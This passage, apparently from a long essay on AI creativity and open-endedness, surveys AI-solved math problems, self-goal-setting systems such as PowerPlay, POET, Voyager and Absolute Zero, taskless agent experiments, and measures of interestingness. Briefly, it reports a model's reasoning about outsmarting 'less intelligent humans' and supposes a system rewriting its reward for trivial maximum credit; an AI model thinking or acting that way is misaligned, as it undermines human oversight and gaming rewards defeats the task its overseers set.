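People still supplied the transform, the rules for circuits and the question. Those rules had always allowed the faster method, so in Wiggins's terms the model found a new item in an existing conceptual space. It may have invented new concepts along the way, but only someone who has studied the proof could tell. Aaronson wrote in October of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but noted that the relevant mathematicians had yet to understand them, so his remark is more an expectation than a judgment.

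### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges in the longest of the shortest routes along its edges between any two corners. A cube has a diameter of 3, because opposite corners are three edges apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a polytope with $n$ faces in $d$ dimensions is always at most $n-d$. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so its diameter equals this limit.

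The question matters for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. The possible plans form a polytope. The simplex method, a standard way to solve these problems, moves along the polytope's edges from corner to corner, so it can't be fast if the best corner is too many edges away.

In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope whose diameter was about 5% greater than Hirsch's limit. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then moved to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which bounds the diameter by some polynomial in $n$ and $d$, such as $n^2d$. Gil Kalai made this conjecture the subject of Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010.

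On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a disproof, with a Lean certificate, showing that the diameter of some families of polytopes grows faster than any polynomial. The diameter is the largest number of steps needed to walk between two vertices along edges. This is true even if a single step may cross a whole face, as long as the face's dimension grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$.

A computer could not have found this counterexample by testing shapes. Huiberts reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Nobody could write down its corners, let alone measure the distances between them, so the model had to describe a family of shapes and prove something about all of them.

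The result also didn't simply confirm what experts already believed. According to Huiberts, some specialists expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. In the same release, OpenAI settled another problem Kalai had posed for a Polymath project, the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap that must appear in any large enough collection of sets. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that the sunflower conjecture turned out to be true.

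The disproof will have little effect on practical software, which doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that slightly shifting the limits makes the simplex method provably fast. The new result shows that no version that visits only exact corners can match that speed in the worst case.

It is unclear whether the disproof contains a new concept. Huiberts accepted it because of the Lean certificate and had not looked at the argument. A certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the original question. The certificate also does not show whether the argument is original. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, adds that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers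 steered the work.

### Known tools in unexpected places

Roman Sauer is one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favorite trick is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a layered object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Sauer found the trick and both papers in the OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that seemed very far apart to him, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

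On this account, the model took a known construction and applied it where nobody had thought to. Boden would probably call that combinational creativity. Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them, so by his own description he works in much the same way. But he discusses only two of the 372 results, and a mathematician is especially likely to notice his own method.

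Other results surprised experts more, because they had thought existing tools were inadequate. The usual way to multiply two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced this to about $n^{2.81}$, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, written $\omega$. In October OpenAI's model showed that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, and in November it proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4.

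Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often heard colleagues insist that $\omega$ was 2. He was less sure, but he never expected a proof that $\omega$ is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open question in computer science. His surprise is evidence that the proof goes well beyond routine use of standard methods, but it doesn't show whether the model needed a new concept or found a use for existing ones that everyone else had missed.

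The same paper contains a result that nobody had requested. To reach the value of $\omega$, the model proved a lower bound on the size of any circuit that decides whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this bound grows faster than the length of the list, whereas earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to it. Researchers had wanted such a result since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after reading the proof.

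This case is a partial exception to the rule that people supply the goals. The model set itself an intermediate goal, and reaching it was a discovery in its own right. But the model pursued this goal only as a step toward something else, and people recognized the result's importance.

### Where the problems came from

Mathematicians had posed nearly all of the problems that AI solved in 2026, and had decided over many years which ones deserved attention. Henry Wilton writes in the Proofs and Prompts collection that open problems have the value the mathematical community has given them. Nicholas Williams adds that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be. The 372 results are not evidence either way about whether a model could do that, because OpenAI had not asked the model for conjectures.

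If the same model answers a list of questions in separate conversations, much of the variety in its answers comes from the list. Someone would have to keep adding good questions for the answers to stay surprising.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, observers must also be able to learn from the answers. A stream of correct proofs that nobody could learn from would not be open-ended for human mathematicians, however many famous problems it settled. Wilton found that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly, and expected mathematicians to need months to check and digest them.

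Good questions may also run out. Tao (2026) warned in September that AI was using up fruitful open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them. Anyone can easily produce more problems, such as finding a digit of pi too far along for any computer to reach, but almost none of these would teach anybody anything. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water.

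## Setting goals

If people run short of good problems, AI systems could perhaps pose their own. Researchers have tried to build systems that do this since 1990. But "setting a goal" can mean four things, and a system that does one may be unable to do the others. An AI system that works on computer programs can serve as an example.

- It chooses subgoals if a user asks for a faster sorting program and it decides to look for the slowest loop first.
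- It picks from a list if its designer supplies a thousand slow programs and it decides which one to work on next.
- It generates goals in a designed space if it writes new programming problems for itself, in a language and under a scoring rule that its designer chose.
- It changes the rule of choice if, without anyone telling it to, it stops picking problems for their difficulty and starts picking them for their usefulness.

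Coding agents already choose subgoals routinely, but those subgoals serve a task that somebody else has set. So the dispute about open-endedness is mainly about the other three abilities.

### Compression progress

An agent without a task needs another way to choose what to do. Psychologists call it intrinsic motivation when people explore for the sake of novelty, surprise or learning itself, and engineers have tried to express this motivation as a number that software can maximize.

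*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes two ways to reward an agent for exploring. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded an agent whenever its predictions failed, on the assumption that errors indicate something it can learn. But such an agent can get stuck watching a TV showing static, which it can never learn to predict. In 1991, he began to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead.

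In the general version, the agent stores everything it has observed, and a program called a compressor looks for shorter ways to encode that history. The reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big)$$

where $h(\le t+1)$ is the history so far, $p(t)$ and $p(t+1)$ are the compressor before and after its latest improvement, and $C$ is the number of bits that the compressor needs for that history. In other words, the agent earns one point for every bit it saves by understanding its past better.

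Suppose the agent can look at three screens, each with 1,000 pixels that are either black or white.

| Screen | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black, already familiar | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A ten-pixel pattern that keeps repeating, not yet noticed | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

Each pixel of the static is a separate coin toss, so on average no description is shorter than a list of all 1,000 pixels, however long the agent watches. Once the compressor finds the repeating pattern, it needs to store only ten pixels and an instruction to repeat them, which might take 30 bits. After that, watching the pattern saves no more bits, and the agent does better by looking elsewhere.

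The old and new compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise, the agent could earn 990 points just by turning from the static to the black screen.

The reward also depends on what the compressor can learn. A short program can compute the digits of π, but they look random to a compressor that only counts which digits tend to follow which, so an agent using that compressor would soon stop getting reward from them.

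This method lets an agent's interests change as it learns, but the formula behind them stays the same. Schmidhuber argues that designers should build in curiosity, because an agent would otherwise waste too much computation discovering the value of curiosity.

### Learning progress and autotelic agents

Compressing an agent's whole history takes a lot of computation. A method that needs less keeps a separate record for each goal and favors the goals on which the agent is improving fastest. Suppose a robot compares its last 20 attempts at each of three goals with the 20 before. It walked across the room 95% of the time in both periods and failed every attempt to catch a fly. But its success at stacking two blocks rose from 30% to 55%, so it practices stacking. Some versions also favor goals on which success is falling, so the robot returns to skills it is forgetting.

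This method needs many attempts at every goal, which is impractical when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to prioritize goals in a large space expressed in language.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that generate their own goals. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it represents, generates, pursues and masters its own goals. An agent driven only by compression progress doesn't qualify, because its reward comes from knowing more and it needn't have any explicit goals.

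In their definition, a goal is a pair,

$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress toward it. For the goal "find a red object", $z_g$ could be the sentence turned into a list of numbers, and $R_g$ could return 1 once the robot is holding something red. An agent that invents a goal has to supply both parts, because without $R_g$ it couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. Setting a goal therefore already requires some ability to judge the result.

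Colas and colleagues add that engineers can often make an ordinary agent autotelic by moving the goal generator inside it. Whether an agent counts as autotelic therefore depends partly on where the system's boundary lies. Asking whether anything the agent learns affects the goals it sets next is more informative.

### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed that software should search for new tasks and the skills to solve them at the same time. The search starts with a solver that can already do some tasks. It looks for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the first such pair that meets three conditions:

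1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can do it.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

Then the search starts again from the changed solver. A new task may also be to solve an old one using less time or memory.

Searching for a task and its solution together can be much easier than searching for a solution to a given task, because the search can stop at a simple task. The search also favors short descriptions. In one implementation, a candidate that takes $\ell$ bits to describe may run for at most $2^{m-\ell}$ steps, so each extra bit halves the time available. The value of $m$ increases by one each time the search fails.

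*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested this on two small neural networks. One network divided the points of a square into two classes. Each new task was to reverse its answer for one point without changing its answers for earlier ones. A nearly straight line separated the classes at first, but it had to bend more as tasks accumulated. The other network moved a small window around a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it invented 67 new sequences of movements and forgot none of them.

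The experiments did not show that these 67 sequences were useful. The three conditions require a task to be new and solvable, but not to be worth doing. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the search might keep adding easy tasks and put off hard ones, and that practice on invented tasks can even slow the learning of tasks people care about. He also expected invention to get harder over time, because each new skill has to leave all the old ones intact.

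### POET and Voyager

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, creates goals that suit the agents it already has. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the goals are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET pairs every course with one agent. It begins with a flat course and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

1. Each agent trains on its own course.
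2. When an agent does well enough, the software makes altered copies of its course, perhaps with a wider gap. It keeps copies that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
3. From time to time, the software tests agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

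The transfers matter because the best preparation for a course is sometimes training on a different kind of course. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle on one knee. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the upright agent back to the flat course, it outperformed the shuffling agent and replaced it. POET eventually produced agents that could cross courses on which the same training method failed from scratch. For the hardest courses, training directly on a sequence of gradually harder versions also failed.

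POET generates its own obstacle courses, but the original version described each one with a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps. Once those numbers reach their limits, it runs out of new courses to generate. A 2020 version used small neural networks to generate the terrain, which allowed far more shapes. Some later systems use a language model to write new environments and judge which ones are interesting.

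Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, uses the language model GPT-4 to choose goals in the computer game Minecraft. It prompts GPT-4 to discover as many diverse things as possible and lists the agent's possessions, its surroundings, and its completed and failed tasks. GPT-4 then proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe once the agent has a wooden one, and writes a program for it. Voyager runs the program, and GPT-4 corrects it when the game reports an error. A separate call to GPT-4 decides whether the task succeeded, and Voyager saves successful programs in a library for later use.

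In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random one, it found 93% fewer items, so its success depended heavily on choosing goals in a sensible order. However, GPT-4's training data contained a lot of writing about Minecraft, including which tools players need first, so much of Voyager's skill at setting goals probably came from people who had already played the game.

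### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write problems for itself and learn from solving them. Every problem involves a short Python program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. If the program reverses a list, for example, the model might have to predict the output for the list 1, 2, 3, or find an input that gives 3, 2, 1. It might also have to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

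For problems about inputs and outputs, a round of training works as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes one that differs from them. The only example it had at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the new program to find the right answer. The software rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice.
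3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights according to how well it did as proposer and as solver.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

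Suppose the model tries each problem eight times. A problem it solves seven times earns the proposer 0.125, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves once earns 0.875. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing, because they give the solver little or nothing to learn from. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

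A 7-billion-parameter coding model that trained this way raised its average score on standard math and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. Its math score rose by 15.2 points even though it trained only on coding problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

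The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Learning to set better problems accounted for only a small part of the gain. In a test with a general-purpose model, the full method raised the score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the score still reached 45.4, which preserved about four fifths of the gain. The score fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer no longer saw its earlier problems. Variety in the problems may therefore have mattered more than training the proposer to judge their difficulty.

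A Llama model trained with this method occasionally wrote disturbing passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting both machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems which set their own tasks still need human oversight.

Later work rewards the proposer differently. R-Zero (2025) uses one copy of a model as the proposer and another as the solver, and gives the proposer the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) rewards the proposer when the solver improves on a separate set of hard problems. This measures learning progress more directly, but someone has to supply the hard problems.

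### What the designers still decide

| System | Kind of goal setting | How it chooses the next goal | What its designers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Choosing subgoals | The model's judgment | Nothing beyond the tools, since users set the task |
| AdA | Picking from a list | Estimated room for improvement | 25 billion tasks and the selection rule |
| *MAGELLAN* | Picking from a list | Predicted learning progress | The goal space and the selection rule |
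| PowerPlay | Generating goals | Whatever is quickest to find and check | The possible solvers and three conditions |
| POET | Generating goals | Altered copies of courses, filtered for difficulty and novelty | The kinds of terrain and the filters |
| Voyager | Generating goals | GPT-4's judgment | The game and the instruction to seek variety |
| Absolute Zero | Generating goals | A proposer trained on the solver's success rate | Python, three types of problem and the reward |

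None of these systems changes the rule by which it chooses goals. PowerPlay comes fairly close in theory, because the solver may learn to suggest its own next task and modification, but every suggestion still has to meet the same three conditions. Zhao and colleagues mention that future work could have the model learn how to turn its proposals into valid problems. That would widen the range of goals without changing the reward.

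Designers have a good reason to keep the rule fixed. If Absolute Zero's model could rewrite its reward, it could give itself the maximum reward for adding two and two, and nothing in the system would penalize this. As with Kahl's test, the system would need a second standard for judging changes to the first.

### Agents with no task

Language-model agents can also run without a reward formula. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note an agent wrote at the end of each cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the results into three patterns.

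| Model | Built something | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 decided to study ant colonies. Some algorithms copy the way ants mark good routes with chemicals called pheromones, and o3 proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad ones. It worked out some of the mathematics, designed an experiment and wrote the code. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. The project was coherent and nobody had requested it, although researchers had studied similar "anti-pheromones" since at least 2002.

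Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict its own behavior. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. For the next test, it decided to predict only the general type of action. This is a small example of an agent changing its criterion after seeing evidence, though the new criterion was also easier to meet.

Eighteen short runs can't establish much about what models do in general. Szeider used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, which may explain some of the consistency, though Grok 4 showed all three patterns at a temperature of 0. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so it did suggest a kind of activity. The operator had some influence too. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked about their conversation in terms of games, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent began reflecting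 on how limits create meaning.

None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for the agents' behavior and does not claim that they are conscious.

### Whether behavior stays tied to prompts

Some philosophers would deny that o3 chose its project in any important sense. The anonymous 2026 philosophy paper *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* distinguishes productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to make new structures from given elements, and creativity is the ability to use productivity freely and appropriately. The distinction goes back to René Descartes, who thought that a machine might produce words when something acted on it but could never respond appropriately to whatever people said.

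A language model does nothing until it receives an input, and then always produces an output. The anonymous author argues that the input is therefore an identifiable cause of everything the model writes, whereas nobody can find a similar cause for what people say. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point about people in 1959, in response to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. Chomsky objected that we can identify the supposed stimulus only after hearing the response, so it explains nothing.

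On this view, better models are more productive but no freer, even when they prove new theorems. The same is true of agents, which take many steps but still work toward their users' goals. A random starting point wouldn't help either, because lacking a cause doesn't make an action appropriate.

The paper also discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days, and some discussed forming unions or starting a religion. But people had registered the agents and told them what to post about, and the software prompted them at intervals to keep participating. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when nobody directs them.

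Szeider's experiment is a harder case for the argument. All the agents began with the same prompt, but one designed an ant algorithm while another thought about the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. The prompt explains why the agents produced anything at all, but someone who knew only the prompt could not have predicted either topic, which is very close to Chomsky's complaint about Skinner.

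Apart from any random sampling, the prompt and the model's weights together determine the output. A defender could point to this, but the weights are part of the model, so much of the explanation then lies inside the system. The anonymous author rejects the same kind of argument when others attribute human speech to complex internal causes, because it doesn't explain why people's words fit the situation. Training at least partly explains why a model's words do.

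Needing an input may also be a fairly shallow limitation, since a timer can restart an agent every minute, and Szeider's agents wrote most of their later inputs themselves. The argument is more plausible when narrowed to the point that developers train models to satisfy people's requests and judge the models by how well they do so.

### Whether creativity requires intention

A related objection is that AI systems can't be creative because they don't intend anything. It assumes that creators must act on goals they consciously represent and desire, a requirement that Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call the Intentional Agency Condition in *Creativity Reconsidered*.

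The philosopher Berys Gaut supports the condition with an example. Suppose you knock over pots of paint, and the paint spills onto a canvas and makes a beautiful, original picture. You haven't been creative, because the picture was pure luck. Other philosophers argue that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and that it makes no sense to praise people for something they weren't responsible for.

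Pearson and colleagues think philosophers should drop the condition, because many people, including experts who don't believe that AI has intentions, already describe AI as creative. In two large collections of English texts, the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in the years up to 2022. This is weak evidence, as Pearson and colleagues partly admit, since some of those texts may deny that AI is creative, and the phrase can also refer to AI that people use for creative work.

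The better argument is that a result can be neither intended nor accidental. It builds on the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison with a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums the guitar, the notes harmonize because of how it is tuned, so the harmony is no accident, even if nobody planned that particular sound. Training might similarly tune a neural network to produce good work.

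Pearson and colleagues add that a creative agent must be able to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random, because a guitar that only ever plays one chord isn't creative. Intentions can be evidence of this ability without being part of it. If a painter tells us what she is going to paint and then paints it, we can rule out luck. Repeated success and the ability to adapt when something goes wrong are also evidence.

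This explains the spilled paint example without the condition, because someone who knocks over paint can't reliably make beautiful pictures that way. It doesn't settle the dispute for people who define creativity by what happens in the creator's mind, and Pearson and colleagues don't claim to refute them.

Even if they are right, an agent could be creative without ever choosing what to work on, because their account requires the agent to be directed toward some goal but allows that goal to come from a user. Conversely, PowerPlay invents its own tasks, but hardly anyone would call the 67 ways it found to move a window creative. Creativity and goal setting are separate abilities, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

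### The regress of goals

Human goals, like those of AI systems, can be traced to outside sources. A mathematician may study prime numbers because a teacher made them exciting, and she may have found them exciting because of a curiosity she was born with. If we keep asking where a goal came from, we always reach something that the person with the goal didn't choose. People who say that AI systems don't set their own goals usually mean that the goals come from something outside the system, such as a prompt, a reward or training data. As with BACON, a standard that disqualifies machines for this reason would disqualify people too.

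Saying that some human choices have no cause doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a choice that happens for no reason looks random, which isn't what anyone means by setting a goal. The anonymous paper on prompts holds that human speech seems neither determined nor random, but doesn't say what else it could be.

Despite the regress, systems can differ in their capacity to set goals. A thermostat and a mathematician both have origins they did not choose, but the thermostat can only regulate the temperature to the setting on its dial. Two differences between them can be tested: how many different goals can develop from the same starting point, and how much the results of pursuing one goal can change later goals and the rule for choosing them.

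By this standard, Absolute Zero does set goals, but only in a limited way. The problems it has already written influence the next ones, and training changes how it writes them, but nothing it discovers can alter the reward formula. People can revise more than that. They evolved desires that tend to produce children, yet many decide not to have any. A scientist may give up a fascinating question because the answer would be dangerous. In both cases, one unchosen motive outweighs another, so people can change the rule without escaping the regress.

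An AI system might do the same if it had several standards and could use what it learned under one to revise another. Most systems that train on their own goals have a single standard, a formula in code that the model can't edit. Szeider's agents had more freedom because they kept their aims in notes they could rewrite, although the weights that shaped the rewriting stayed fixed. Ten cycles were too few to show whether such an agent would keep finding new aims or settle into a few habits. A better test would run agents for thousands of cycles from many prompts, let them act on the world, and check whether their aims change in response to what they find.

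## Judging what is good or interesting

A system that sets its own goals also has to judge which results are worth keeping. A short test can show whether a sorting program is faster, but no test can settle whether a picture is striking or whether a strange idea deserves a year of work. Researchers use the term "interestingness" for the quality that makes an artifact worth keeping or building on, whether or not it serves a fixed target.

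### What it takes to have an evaluator of one's own

Suppose a program evolves pictures and can keep only a few. If it keeps the symmetrical ones, it has a fixed verifier. A few lines of code can check whether each picture is symmetrical, and the rule stays the same however many pictures pass.

If the program instead uses a language model to judge which pictures people would like, it relies on taste learned from human text. That taste covers far more cases than a rule about symmetry, but the model's weights don't change while the program runs.

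The program would have its own evaluator if the standard were part of the system and the system's discoveries could change it, wherever the standard first came from. For example, the program might keep some lopsided pictures by accident, find that they have more varied descendants than the symmetrical ones, and begin to prefer lopsided pictures. This definition is close to Kahl's test for evaluative control and leads to the same regress, since the program needs some reason to prefer varied descendants.

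### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang point out that AI has advanced fastest where output can be checked automatically and with little effort, as in programming and formal proof. They use the term "verifier gap" for two difficulties that arise in other fields.

Sometimes a test exists but is slow or expensive. A drug candidate may need years of clinical trials, and a new material may need stress tests and a trial of large-scale production. The criteria for success are clear, but the results come too late to guide a search that makes thousands of attempts.

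In other cases, the right standard depends on concepts that nobody has invented yet. An arithmetic checker that recognizes only the counting numbers would reject −2 as the answer to 3 − 5, however long we waited. Negative numbers proved useful through the algebra that people later built with them, which the checker cannot express. Cao and Yang argue similarly that entropy, genes and markets mattered because of later theories and institutions, not because they scored well on a measure that already existed.

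Cao and Yang suggest that an open-ended system may need many explorers who hold on to apparently useless concepts until a use turns up, as scientists collectively do. But most of these concepts will never become useful, and no system can store and revisit them all, so it still needs a way to guess which ones to keep.

### Picbreeder

A website called Picbreeder shows what can happen when people make such guesses. It opened in 2008 and let visitors breed pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the center and returning a color. A visitor looked at a grid of pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software made slightly altered copies of the parents' networks, and the visitor chose again. The visitor could publish a picture at any point, and anyone else could use it as a starting point.

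Nobody gave the visitors a target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the surviving record contains 9,758 published pictures with their full ancestry. Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but one lasted 765. Some people had strong preferences. A prolific user called BurnedDirt liked clean shapes and straight lines, while others liked insects or faces.

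One visitor published a picture of a car whose published ancestors included a face, an eye and a frog. Nobody who wanted a car would have started by breeding faces, because a face looks no more like a car than a random blob does. The people who kept the face, the eye and the frog simply liked them. Researchers call such intermediate results stepping stones.

Researchers later used pictures from the site as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, which now kept whatever looked most like the target. It failed to find them again. The failure shows that resemblance to the goal can be a poor guide to the next step. It doesn't support a general argument against objectives, though it is sometimes used to make one. Earle and colleagues note that the search does better if it also preserves variety, and that a standard training method reproduces the pictures well if someone fixes the network's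 structure in advance.

### Rewarding novelty

Picbreeder led Stanley, one of its creators, to ask whether a search might work better if it collected stepping stones and ignored where it was heading. The result was novelty search, which Stanley and Joel Lehman introduced in 2008. It scores each candidate by how much its behavior differs from what the search has already found:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

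Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviors among the current candidates and an archive of past ones, and dist measures how different two behaviors are. If $k$ is 3 and the nearest behaviors are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the candidate scores 3. Candidates with high scores become parents, and those above a threshold also enter the archive, so later candidates that behave similarly score lower.

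Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. In the hard maze, a dead end ran close to the goal, so robots that drove into it scored well. The correct route first led away from the goal. Novelty search used no information about the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where no robot had finished before.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
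|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (parents chosen at random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts. In the hard maze, choosing parents by their closeness score worked no better than choosing them at random.

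When the researchers removed two outer walls from the maze, novelty search almost always failed. The walls had helped select for useful behavior by limiting where the robots could go. Without them, robots could reach endless new positions by driving off into empty space, and learning to get around the maze was no longer the easiest way to do something new.

The designers also did part of the judging when they defined a robot's behavior as its final position. If they had measured its average speed instead, the search would have produced robots with many different speeds, and few of them might have reached the goal. The archive changes which positions count as new, but the search cannot change the designers' decision to compare positions.

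### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not measure quality, so a robot that falls over in a new way scores as well as one that walks in a new way. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which searches for varied solutions and also scores their performance.

Suppose an engineer wants fast walking robots of many shapes. The engineer chooses two features, height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The software then repeatedly picks a robot from the grid, alters it, measures the new robot's height, weight and speed, and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the software stores the new one there. A short, heavy robot competes only with other short, heavy robots, so it can stay in the grid even if tall ones are much faster.

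The grid becomes an archive of good but different solutions, and any of them can be the parent of a better robot in another cell. The archive also gives a robot alternatives to try if it breaks and its usual way of moving no longer works.

The engineer chose both the features and the score. A robot that learned to swim would get no credit for it, because swimming isn't one of the grid's features. The number of cells is also fixed, so the search may eventually fill every cell that can hold a robot with one it can't improve.

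### Asking a language model what is interesting

In novelty search and MAP-Elites, people state in advance which differences matter. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that no formula can adequately capture interestingness, because a search that maximizes a formula tends to find results that satisfy it without being interesting. Measures of learning progress have this weakness too, since an agent could keep improving forever at laying out silverware in slightly different arrangements.

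Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the judge instead. People often write about what they find fascinating or dull, so a model trained on that text should have picked up much of their taste. The software first gives each task a weight based on the agent's recent progress. The language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent does well and labels the others as interesting or boring. The software multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001, so the agent practices them very rarely.

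The main test used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the software chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
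|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgment | 82 | 14 |

The agent that mostly ignored the boring tasks still learned more of them, presumably because the skills carried over. When the researchers replaced the language model with a perfect judge that used their own labels, the results hardly changed.

That comparison also shows how little the experiment tested. The researchers had already decided which tasks were interesting, and their prompt included examples of how to choose. GPT-3, the model tested, recognized that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. This is useful, but far short of recognizing the value of something nobody has seen before.

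Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their system invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes the code for them:

1. The software picks a random task from an archive, finds the most similar ones, and shows them to a language model along with whether the robot succeeded. The model proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
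2. A language model writes a program for the simulated world, the reward, and a separate check for success.
3. Another call to a language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on a similar one. If it keeps failing, the model may revise the task a limited number of times. The archive records the task either way.

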